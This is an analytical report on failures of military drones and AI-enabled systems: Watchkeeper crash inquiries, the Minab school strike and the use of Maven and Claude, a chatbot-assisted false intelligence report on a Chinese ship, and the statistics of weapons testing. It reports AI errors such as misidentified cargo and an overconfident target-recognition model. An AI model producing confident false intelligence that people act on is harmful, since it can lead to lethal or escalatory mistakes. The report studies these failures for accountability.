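The panel made 38 recommendations, 26 of them to the two contractors. Two were for changes to the flight computer. Thales was to fit more reliable parts and redesign the system so that it could check whether the backup was in the right mode. The mode check would address the hazard directly, whatever caused the main computer to fail, while better parts would only make switches to the backup rarer. The panel also recommended publishing the meaning of the codes, which would help only if crews then refused to fly.

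Reports were often published too late to influence the next flight. The *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) came out on 12 August 2016, nine months after WK006 had crashed with the same override engaged. The two crashes of 2017 were only seven weeks apart. The ministry paused flying, then resumed trials, but The Register was still asking for an explanation that November. The *Service Inquiry report into the Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle* (2019) came out on 11 April 2019, ten months after the loss of WK050.

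The armed forces could act on the panels' findings before the reports were published. The WK043 panel had orders to report any continuing danger immediately to the head of the Defence Safety Authority. The panel for the earlier 2017 crash signed its findings, the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019), in April 2018. That was two months before WK050 crashed and a year before the public could read the report on either 2017 accident.

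The panel for the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) finished its work in August 2016, so its findings on Master Override were available before the 2017 crashes. The comparison of the four accidents does not mention the override in either 2017 crash. The omission is weak evidence that crews had learned to use it properly, because both aircraft crashed before they came in to land.

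### Losses, flying hours and retirement

The Army reported in August 2020 that Watchkeeper had flown more than 3,000 hours since 2010. Five of the aircraft had crashed by then, or about one every 600 hours. Five crashes are too few to give a precise rate. If they occurred independently at a constant rate, the 95 per cent range runs from one crash in about 260 hours to one in about 1,850.

Flight hours are also a poor measure of exposure, because several of Watchkeeper's crashes happened on landing. The Army's 21 patrols over the English Channel in September and October 2020 lasted 3.2 hours on average. If earlier flights were as long, 3,000 hours would mean about 930 landings, and the three landing crashes before August 2020 would be a rate of one per 310 landings. Many training and test flights were probably shorter, which would mean more landings and a lower rate.

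Watchkeeper was originally due to reach a first operational capability by June 2010 and a full one in 2013, but the Army did not declare full capability until November 2018. James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, put the programme's cost at £1.35 billion in June 2023, including work on airfields. In *Written evidence submitted by Mr David C*, David C, who had managed the Watchkeeper capability, gave his own opinion that the programme was still being delivered while it was already in service and awaiting a midlife upgrade. This overlap also complicated safety work, because crews had to move between versions. The pilots of WK043 were on only their second flight with the new version.

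In November 2024, the Defence Secretary, John Healey, announced that Watchkeeper would retire by March 2025, 17 years earlier than planned. He gave cost as the reason, and newer drones had become much cheaper, but the crashes may also have made the aircraft easier to give up. The government later extended Watchkeeper's service to March 2027, according to a parliamentary answer in October 2025.

### An American crash explained by its manufacturer

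The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters and carry out more of a mission by themselves. One of them, a General Atomics YFQ-42A, crashed just after take-off near Gray Butte, California, on 6 April 2026. Sözcü's *ABD'nin harp uçağı elinde patladı! Hava savaşında dengeleri değiştirecekti* reported that nobody was hurt and that the company suspended all test flights of the type.

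General Atomics later attributed the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (Ryan, *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*). The company changed the software and resumed flying after safety reviews. Its president said the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot (Aviation Week, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). By 2 December, a YFQ-42A had launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay in an Air Force test (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

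The manufacturer's explanation is plausible, since an autopilot that uses the wrong centre of gravity can move the controls too much or too little. But General Atomics wants to sell the aircraft, and its account is only a few sentences long. The WK043 report, by contrast, lists alerts by the minute and explains why investigators rejected other causes. An official report on the YFQ-42A may still follow. *'Misaligned' fan blades, loss of thrust caused Thunderbird F-16 crash* (Stassis, 2026) did not report the cause of that crewed jet's crash in late 2025 until the following September.

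Other buyers would need to know whether a person entered a wrong weight or the software miscalculated it, because they would guard against the first error by checking what people type and against the second by simulating take-offs across the whole range of fuel and weapon loads. The company's account also does not specify whether any part of the autopilot used a learned model, whether simulations had covered the load the aircraft carried that day, or what test showed that the new software had corrected the fault.

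## Targeting and intelligence errors in 2026, and the difficulty of showing what AI contributed

The Watchkeeper investigators could check what the crew believed against recorded flight data. Outsiders have no such records for two errors that American forces made in 2026, during the war with Iran. On 28 February, American missiles destroyed a school in Minab, in southern Iran. That spring, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report an analyst had produced with a chatbot. In both cases staff were using AI-enabled systems, and most of the public evidence comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

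AI may be in use when something goes wrong but not be the cause. The data may have been so wrong that anyone relying on it would have made the same mistake. A learned model may have drawn a false conclusion from sound data. Or the people checking the result may have had too little time or information to catch either kind of error. These explanations can overlap.

### The strike on the school in Minab

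Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds on the first day of the war. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead, while Amnesty International counted 156 people, including 120 children. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

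The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images from 2013 show one compound. By 2016, a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance.

The first findings leaked within two weeks. On 11 March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to the summary of the newspaper's report in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Human Rights Watch rejected the idea that this was a "blameless mistake", because the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target.

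Later reports suggest that the military had several chances to correct the error. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), citing CNN, reports that before the war analysts updated records on mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites until last.

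The targeting system also carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date. Three people told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes despite these warnings. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who assess risks to civilians by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled a few posts. Nobody from the team reviewed the school site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether one would have raised doubts.

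The accounts of the imagery are hard to reconcile. *Minab School Strike*, in The Free Press Journal, cites a New York Times finding that targeters relied on satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. Those images would date from around early 2019, but commercial images from 2018 already show painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The targeters may have had older or poorer images than the report suggests, which would be a fault in the data, or the school may have been visible but unrecognised, which would be a fault in the checking.

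Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon still described the strike as under investigation. That month, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It judged that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

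### What Maven and Claude did in the campaign

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources for planning and targeting. One of the models available through it was Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which generates text in response to written instructions. Olson's *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how exactly?* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude hours earlier, after a dispute with Anthropic.

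*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 342 a day.

These figures describe the campaign as a whole. No published account establishes whether Claude processed the Minab record, summarised it or affected its priority. According to the Los Angeles Times, the site had been wrongly labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility before it entered Maven, and it later emerged as a recommended target for the first day. A model could still have moved the site up the target list.

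Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express. The newspaper adds that the available reporting does not establish that AI independently chose the school. Neither point shows how carefully anyone examined the school as a target. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

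Staff used to spend hours preparing target lists, but before the attack on Iran they did much of this work in several minutes with Maven. If a list had contained 1,000 targets and taken five minutes, staff would have had 0.3 seconds per target, too little to examine each one. The length of the lists isn't public, and reviewers had later chances to stop a strike.

Some Central Command staff also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Whether this was a reliability failure depends on what the staff were entitled to expect. If the contract did not require Maven to check the age of a record, the software may have met its specification. The buyer may instead have failed to order a necessary check, or to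 tell users that Maven did not perform it.

CNN's report that the targeting system did contain warnings makes the staff's expectation harder to interpret. If Maven didn't display warnings from the underlying databases, users may have taken their absence as a sign that a record was current. If Maven did display them, the more important failure was the decision to proceed. The remedy would be a change to the interface in the first case and to the rules for approving a strike in the second.

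After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. No published test shows how many outdated records they miss, or whether they would have flagged the school.

### How far the outdated record explains Minab

In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, Michael Santoro (2026) argues that Minab was a failure of information, because a person who consulted the same database would have reached the same conclusion as any software. He contrasts this with a system that correctly detects one fighter misusing a civilian vehicle but then generalises badly and treats all similar vehicles as military. He wants better intelligence procedures for the first problem and better testing of models for the second.

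An earlier error that involved no large language model gives his view some support. In 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA identified the wrong building as the target. Checks missed the error because military databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

But Santoro published his article in June, before CNN reported the warnings and Bloomberg reported the reliance on Maven. His comparison assumes that a person would look only at the database. A person who also saw the 2019 note, a warning about the record's age or a recent photograph could have reached a different conclusion. The strike probably wouldn't have happened without the outdated record, but the record doesn't explain why so many people acted on it.

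The evidence that a model made an error is much weaker. Claude could have left the date out of a summary of the site's record, or an image-recognition model could have labelled the building as military, but no published finding describes either error. Palantir's denial does not rule them out, because the company has an interest in the answer and has not published the logs.

The evidence of weak checking is stronger. CNN and Bloomberg relied on people who knew about the decisions or the investigation, and both found that commanders had put speed ahead of updating records. The sources may have had reasons to blame commanders or the staffing cuts, and the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. Even so, the claims about the warnings and the analyst's note are specific enough for an investigator to verify.

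The best argument of those who blame AI is that software let commanders attack more targets than their staff could check. This argument doesn't require showing that a model made a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff can prepare 200 targets a day by hand, that 2 per cent of records wrongly describe a civilian site as military, and that careful checks catch 90 per cent of these errors. That leaves 200 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.4 wrong strikes a day. If software lets the same staff prepare 1,000 targets a day, but hurried checks catch only half the errors, there are 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 wrong strikes a day. That is 25 times as many, although the data are no worse and the software makes no errors of its own.

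Automation bias could further reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch. Kane and Chaudhry argue that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates may encourage users to defer to a language model. The mechanism is plausible, and researchers have tested it in experiments, but nobody has shown that a reviewer accepted the Minab target because of how Maven or Claude presented it.

Defenders of the technology can reply that commanders chose the pace. Bloomberg's sources attributed the rush to the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack. Armed forces also attacked large numbers of targets before language models existed. But by Kane and Chaudhry's comparison, the pace in Iran was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. AI may therefore have made this pace possible without being the reason for it.

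The public evidence best supports the explanation that an outdated record reached commanders through a hurried process with weak checks. Maven contributed at least by speeding up that process, and probably also because some staff trusted it to do a check it did not do. It is still unknown whether a learned model made the outcome more likely in any other way.

### The report on the Chinese ship

CNN's account of the ship incident, by Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, appeared on 18 September 2026. The false report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises CNN's findings, events unfolded as follows:

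1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied information about the ship's manifest, which lists its cargo.
2. A special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine it alongside public information and secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals.
3. The chatbot misidentified the cargo.
4. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated across the military.
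5. Officials treated the report as ordinary intelligence and prepared to intercept the ship.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it and found the error.

CNN had four sources for the move to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is an opinion about how China would have reacted. Flight records could, however, confirm the claim that aircraft were already in the air.

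The error therefore got past the analyst and the first people who received the report, but later readers caught it, which makes the case a near miss. CNN's account, as relayed elsewhere, does not explain what prompted the closer look. If it was a mandatory review before any boarding, a safeguard worked, but if one officer happened to become suspicious, the next false report might get through.

Other outlets disagree about what the chatbot did. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst gave it both the secret and the public information, while The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the chatbot as drawing on both. If the chatbot searched for information itself, it could have retrieved records about the wrong ship, and it almost certainly ran on a government network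 with access to secrets. If the analyst supplied everything, the choice of documents could have contributed to the error. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government tool.

Headlines can mislead about AI's role. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) uses "AI-assisted" in its summary instead. That description fits the evidence better, because a person asked the question, accepted the answer and sent the report.

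### Data, model and review in the ship case

The evidence for a model error is stronger here than at Minab, because CNN's sources specifically said that the chatbot misidentified the cargo. But the real cargo is not public, and it may have been equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, such as certain pumps or valves, which a person might also have found suspicious. American intelligence made a similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none.

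The analyst's question could also have affected the answer. A chatbot may reply differently when asked what a cargo is than when asked how it could be used to build a bomb. The second use of AI, during formatting, could also have introduced an error. If the first answer was that the equipment "could" have nuclear uses, and the software then rewrote this as a firm statement, the worst mistake happened at that stage. CNN's sources place the error in the first step, but nobody outside the military can check this without seeing the two exchanges.

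General figures on chatbot errors are little help in estimating how likely this error was. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. That is a reason for analysts to verify a chatbot's answers. But HalluLens dates from 2025, so it did not cover models released since then, and recalling a fact is different from interpreting a manifest that the user has supplied.

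The report clearly wasn't checked carefully enough before the analyst released it, since nobody compared its main claim with the manifest closely enough to find the mistake. Its standard format probably made the problem worse by giving readers no reason to treat it differently from other reports. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that it isn't publicly known what checks were applied before the release or whether the analyst knew about the error.

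Officials told CNN that there is no single standard for checking AI-produced information, and some said that analysts were under pressure to work faster. Supervisors should verify an alarming claim whoever or whatever produced it, which is one reason to see this as an ordinary intelligence failure. But a chatbot can add to the checking they must do, because it lets one analyst produce many polished reports quickly. An analyst who copied a chatbot's conclusion instead of working through the documents may also be unable to explain which line of the manifest caused concern.

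CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence services, but did not give the number needed to calculate an error rate. More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI service, within five months, entering tens of millions of prompts. Most of these prompts probably had nothing to do with intelligence, and the ship analyst may have used a different tool. An error rate would be better based on the number of intelligence reports that analysts had prepared with AI.

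### The records that would separate the explanations

Investigators would need the following records, none of which is public:

| Record | Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | The site's database entry, its past changes and the images used | The manifest and signals intelligence |
| Prompts and outputs | Any model's summary or ranking of the site | Both exchanges with AI, before and after formatting |
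| Model version | Every model that processed the record | The chatbot's name, version and settings |
| Alerts and labels | Whether a warning appeared and who dismissed it | Whether the report disclosed the use of AI |
| Review times | When each reviewer opened and approved the target | When readers checked the report, and why |

Investigators could test whether the data caused the error in the ship case by giving the original documents to ten analysts who don't know the story and have no chatbot. If eight of them also concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components, the documents would be the main problem. If none did, the chatbot or the way the analyst used it would be a more likely cause.

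They could also run the same prompts and documents through the same version of the chatbot 100 times. If it made the error 90 times, a modest test before release would probably have revealed it. If it made the error only twice, a test of 30 trials would have missed it more than half the time (0.98^30 is about 0.55), and the military would have had to rely more on people checking each report.

Minab would require a different experiment. Targeters could review a set of sites, some with outdated records. Half the targeters would use Maven and half older tools, and some in each group would have only a few minutes instead of the usual time. If they approved the sites with outdated records mainly when time was short, whichever tool they used, the pace would be the likelier cause. If mainly Maven users approved those sites, even with the usual time, investigators should look at Maven's display and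 how far users trusted it.

Logs can show that a reviewer had a record open for two minutes, but not whether the reviewer read the date. A language model's explanation of its own answer may also be inaccurate, so repeated trials are stronger evidence of why it made a mistake.

A repeat test also requires the original model, which the military may soon replace. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Investigators may no longer be able to reproduce either case unless someone preserved the model versions used that spring, their settings and the data they could access.

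## Tests and trials before fielding

Unlike the investigators of the Minab strike and the false ship report, testers can choose the conditions, start the recorders beforehand and repeat the same event. How much they can conclude depends mainly on how many trials they run and how closely those trials resemble later use.

### What a clean series of trials proves

Suppose the drone detector from the first section has a fixed chance p of missing a drone in each trial, regardless of what happened in the others. The chance that it catches every drone in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen no misses can calculate the highest p at which that result would still occur with some chosen probability. If they choose 5 per cent, they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and get p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

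Solving for p gives 9.5 per cent for 30 clean trials and 1.0 per cent for 300. The rule of thumb used earlier, three divided by the number of trials, comes from the same equation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n × p is about 3.

This figure is an upper limit, and the true miss rate may be far lower or even zero. It means that if the detector missed more than 9.5 per cent of drones, fewer than one in 20 series of 30 trials would have no misses. A single miss in the 30 trials would raise the limit considerably.

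| Trials | Upper limit after no misses | Upper limit after one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

To show a miss rate below 1 per cent, testers need 299 trials with no misses, or 473 with one. To avoid the extra 174 trials, programme staff may be tempted to blame the miss on the test, perhaps because the target drone flew off course, and exclude it. Excluding it is sometimes right, but is more convincing if the testers wrote down in advance what would make a trial invalid.

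### Why real trials usually prove less

The calculation assumes independent trials, but ten flights on one afternoon have the same light, wind and crew. If testers fly ten times on each of three days, and whether the detector works depends only on the weather, they have only three independent trials. The limit then rises from 9.5 to 63 per cent.

Most cases fall between these extremes. A standard way to estimate the equivalent number of independent trials is to divide the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With ten flights a day and a correlation of 0.5, 30 flights are equivalent to about 5.5 independent ones, so the miss rate could be as high as about 42 per cent.

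An overall score can also hide a weakness in particular conditions. If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, 290 against open sky and ten against trees, the upper limit on its failure rate against trees is 26 per cent, because only ten trials tested it there.

An enemy will look for a detector's weak spots, so its miss rate in combat can be much higher than random testing suggests. If one paint scheme in 100 hides a drone from the detector, it will miss 1 per cent of drones when enemies choose their paint at random. But an enemy who tries 100 schemes has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99^100), and using it on every drone would raise the miss rate to nearly 100 per cent. Testers can ask a team to play the enemy, but if the team finds nothing, they can't convert that result into a failure rate, because it depends on how skilled the team was and how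 long it had.

Schmidt and Guertin (2026), both former directors of DOT&E, write in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that "no test fully anticipates a wily opponent", and conclude that armed forces need systems they can change quickly. The Navy updated Aegis software on a ship at sea in 2024, and the Pentagon's Replicator project awarded some drone contracts within 110 days, compared with the 12 to 18 months that used to be typical.

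Quick updates to a detector help against new tactics, but each one weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If the makers release a new version every month and testers run ten live trials of each, they will have run 300 trials after 30 months. Even if all 300 are clean, the ten trials of any one version show only that its failure rate is below about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Testers can carry some evidence forward by running old recordings through the new version. This checks whether it still handles past conditions, but not how it handles a type of drone that nobody has recorded.

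Simulation is the usual way to make up for a shortage of trials, because a computer can run thousands of engagements overnight. Schmidt and Guertin support its use but warn that it can't yet fully replace live trials and can produce over-optimistic results when it doesn't match reality. For example, if every run represents trees as a plain green background, more runs will make the result more precise but not more accurate.

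### What official guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's 2024 test manual, described in the first section, addresses several of these problems with its hidden dataset and its criteria for retesting. The department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued in 2023, requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and new tests if a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The directive doesn't specify how many trials are enough.

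DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommends a method called design of experiments, in which testers plan combinations of conditions so that each trial provides information about several of them. For the drone detector, they might choose two light levels, three backgrounds, two sizes of drone and two kinds of weather. That makes 24 combinations, or 48 trials if they run each one twice. Sixteen of these would be against trees. If all 16 passed without a failure, the limit for trees would be 17 per cent, which is lower than the 26 per cent from the 300 badly chosen trials above.

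An older American case shows why the test data should differ from the training data. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition model that had worked well on data from a sensor viewing a missile at a slant. It was right only about 25 per cent of the time on data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, yet its confidence was about 90 per cent. This is one official's account of an experiment, and current models may behave differently.

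Testers can check whether a model is overconfident by grouping its answers by stated confidence and measuring how often each group is right. If only 25 of 100 answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right, operators will trust answers that are likely to be wrong. An average accuracy score would not reveal this problem.

Applying the guidance also takes staff. DOT&E wants more specialists in software and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems, and a simulated range for testing autonomous systems. But in August 2025 it had too few staff to observe a cyber test of the department's office software.

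### What the test office found in 2025

In the year to September 2025, DOT&E rated the testing adequate in 16 of 26 system evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Reasons for the lower ratings included fielding before any operational test, differences between the tested and fielded versions, and poor simulations.

The office had enough evidence to judge whether 11 systems were operationally effective, meaning that units could complete their missions with them. Four were effective, four partly effective and three ineffective. Only three of 13 systems were operationally suitable, a judgement that covers reliability, availability, safety and training. Over the previous nine years, 53 per cent of systems had been effective and 48 per cent suitable.

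These figures don't show that weapons are getting worse. If each system had the same independent chance of passing, four passes out of 11 would be consistent with a true pass rate of 11 to 69 per cent. The mix of systems also changes from year to year. Most systems in the report are crewed vehicles, weapons, sensors or office software, so the totals don't measure how well military AI performs.

Evidence from a trial can shrink quickly, as it did for Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2, a launcher the Army is developing for air and missile defence. DOT&E doesn't mention machine learning in its account of the system. Soldiers operated a prototype platoon in New Mexico from July to November 2024, and testers planned to add many simulated engagements to the live firings.

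Nobody had accredited the missile simulation for this purpose before the trial began, and it failed to simulate the missile's flight in most engagements. DOT&E discarded these results, so it judged effectiveness from two live missile flights. The testers had also cancelled a flight against multiple targets. Even if both live shots succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 78 per cent. The soldiers showed that they could defeat some of the intended threats, but the trial couldn't establish how often. The Army deployed prototypes to South Korea in fiscal 2025 and planned further testing for 2026.

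### Uncrewed systems that reached decisions before their tests

DOT&E's report covers several uncrewed systems with some autonomy. The entries for the four below don't mention a learned model, and autonomy doesn't require one, as Watchkeeper showed. These entries are still relevant to AI, because a programme that skips tests of an uncrewed aircraft's radio or ground station would probably find it even harder to test a model that changes every month.

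The MQ-25 is an uncrewed aircraft that will refuel other aircraft from carriers. Boeing flew a prototype between 2019 and 2021, and in December 2022 the Navy chose to use data from those flights to support its decision to begin production. DOT&E judged this evidence inadequate. The prototype differed from the later design in its internal structure, fuel system and communications, and Boeing had controlled it from its own ground station instead of the one the Navy will use. DOT&E hadn't observed the flights, which Boeing had paid for and run.

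The Navy received its first test aircraft of the later design only in May 2025, and by then production delays had postponed the decision. DOT&E approved a new test plan in November 2025. It wants the Navy to carry out a proper assessment, including flights from a carrier, before declaring the aircraft ready for operations.

The MQ-25 dispute bears on a wider argument about whether early test evidence should count towards the final verdict. Schmidt and Guertin want validated developmental tests to contribute to operational findings sooner, and DOT&E plans to make more use of contractors' own tests. Both changes would give testers more trials for the same money. But DOT&E also lists a lack of operational context in developmental tests as a recurring problem. Early evidence is most useful when an independent tester has seen the trials and can confirm that the version, controls and conditions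 match those the unit will have.

The Navy declared an early version of the MQ-4C Triton, a high-altitude surveillance aircraft, ready for operations in July 2023 and has since fielded five more aircraft without operational testing of their effectiveness or reliability. A formal operational test, due in January 2023, had not begun when DOT&E wrote its report. Faults in the equipment that collects electronic signals had prevented realistic trials, and the Navy had not shown that it could reliably get the data off the aircraft. DOT&E concluded that Triton's effectiveness in its main signals-intelligence missions "remains unknown".

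The Navy has reason to hurry because Triton is part of its plan to replace an older spy plane. A commander may reasonably prefer an unproven aircraft to none, but should know which functions nobody has tested.

In June 2025, the Secretary of the Navy certified that Littoral Combat Ships with a package of mine-hunting equipment could replace older minesweepers in the Middle East. The package includes an uncrewed boat that tows a sonar or sweeps for mines. The Navy conducted no operational tests of it that year. DOT&E considers the boat's sweeping system unsuitable, as it did in 2022.

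The package's two helicopter systems, one that detects mines by laser and one that destroys them, entered service in fiscal 2016 without full operational testing. The Navy doesn't intend to run the missing performance trials. It has supplied data from fleet use, which DOT&E found insufficient. A general problem with such data is that nobody knows how many mines a system missed, as testers would on a range where they had laid the mines themselves.

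The most autonomous of the four systems is the Army's Air Launched Effects, a family of small drones that helicopters and other aircraft release to fly ahead of them. The Army wants the drones in a group to redistribute their tasks when one is lost or added. It scheduled a demonstration for summer 2024 but cancelled it because the technology wasn't mature. In July 2025, the Army moved the programme to the faster pathway for urgent needs, and DOT&E stopped overseeing it. Outsiders will therefore probably have to rely on the Army, the manufacturers or journalists for news of later trials.

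### Anduril's failures in trials and in Ukraine

The prototype launch canister for those Army drones is called Altius and comes from Anduril, an American company that also makes Lattice, software for controlling uncrewed vehicles. In November 2025, Reuters and The Wall Street Journal reported a series of failures involving Anduril's products (The Wall Street Journal, *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’*, 2025).

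The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects press reports of AI failures. Its entry *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* lists about 30 articles, with AI-generated comments on each. Many are versions of the same two reports, so they aren't 30 independent confirmations.

The most serious trial failure occurred during a Navy exercise in May 2025, when uncrewed boats using Lattice stopped responding to commands and drifted, endangering other vessels. According to the OECD summaries, the Navy warned of "extreme risk" and possible loss of life if the problems weren't corrected. Stopping may be the safest response for a boat that loses its instructions in open water, but it's more dangerous near other vessels, and a test of one boat alone would not reveal this. The summaries describe the software as AI-based but don't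 identify a learned model as the cause. A broken radio link or a rejected command could have had the same effect.

In another trial, Anduril's Anvil, a drone built to knock other drones out of the air, started a large fire. Some of the OECD summaries attribute the fire to a crashed drone and others to a counter-drone system. Both descriptions can be right, because Anvil is a drone used as a counter-drone system. The fire is evidence about the safety of the test and the hardware, but provides little evidence about how well Anvil recognises or catches its targets.

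In November 2025, two Altius drones failed in US Air Force tests, Reuters reported. According to the OECD summaries, both crashed, one after falling 8,000 feet. Altius can launch from the ground, air or sea, and depending on the model it can attack distant targets or stay in the air for hours.

Anduril's drones also had trouble in Ukraine, where they faced Russian jamming. Reuters reported setbacks for Ghost, the company's surveillance drone, and the OECD summaries say Ukrainian forces stopped using Anduril drones after frequent crashes. Because these failures happened in combat, Anduril can't explain them as part of a trial.

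The company replied in general terms that failures are part of development, according to the OECD monitor's paraphrase. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, had claimed in March 2025 that Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets", according to Reuters.

Neither the crashes nor Luckey's claim gives a failure rate, because the number of flights is not given for either. If the Air Force flew Altius only twice that month, two crashes would suggest a true failure rate of at least 22 per cent. If it flew 100 times, two crashes would be compatible with a rate of no more than about 6 per cent. Similarly, a few drones could have destroyed enough very expensive targets to produce Luckey's figure while many others missed.

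The OECD monitor classified one publication's version of the Reuters report as an "incident", meaning that harm has occurred, and another's as a "hazard", meaning only that it could. Anyone counting incidents would get a different total depending on which version they used.

### Two accidents with drone boats

In July 2025, the US Navy held a test off California to show its best autonomous boats. One stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, made the boats, according to *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) by Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision.

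The software fault explains why the first boat stopped but not why the second one hit it. A boat that navigates by itself has to avoid stationary objects. Investigators can establish the speed and angle of the collision from the video, but to find the cause they would also need to know who or what was steering the second boat, whether its sensors detected the first, and whether its software received a command to turn.

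In a separate Navy test a few weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat was thrown into the water in an accident involving another autonomous vessel. Reuters based its account of the wider programme on about a dozen people familiar with it. That is fairly strong evidence that several setbacks occurred, but it doesn't replace a count of tests.

Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said the Navy would need to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats can and can't do, Dawn reported. Early trials are a reasonable way to learn this. But the support boat's captain was put at risk before anyone knew those limits, so trials of immature boats also need distance between people and machines, and a reliable way to stop the engines.

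### When failure in a trial is good news

Anduril's reply is partly right. A trial programme with no failures may have avoided difficult conditions, and a buyer who punishes every crash will encourage companies to run easy tests or keep quiet about failures. It is much better for a drone to crash in testing than in war. The crashes alone therefore don't show that Anduril's products are worse than those of a company that tests less or discloses less.

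A test failure is useful only if it leads to improvements before people depend on the product. But Luckey delivered the first of Taiwan's Altius drones in August 2025, three months before the two failures in the Air Force tests. Taiwan's army told Reuters that it had received 131 Anduril drones that year, and declined to comment on their performance. Taiwan's purchase continued as planned, according to a headline in the OECD list. Its drones may differ from those that crashed, but without the version numbers and the cause of the crashes, outsiders cannot tell whether they share the fault.

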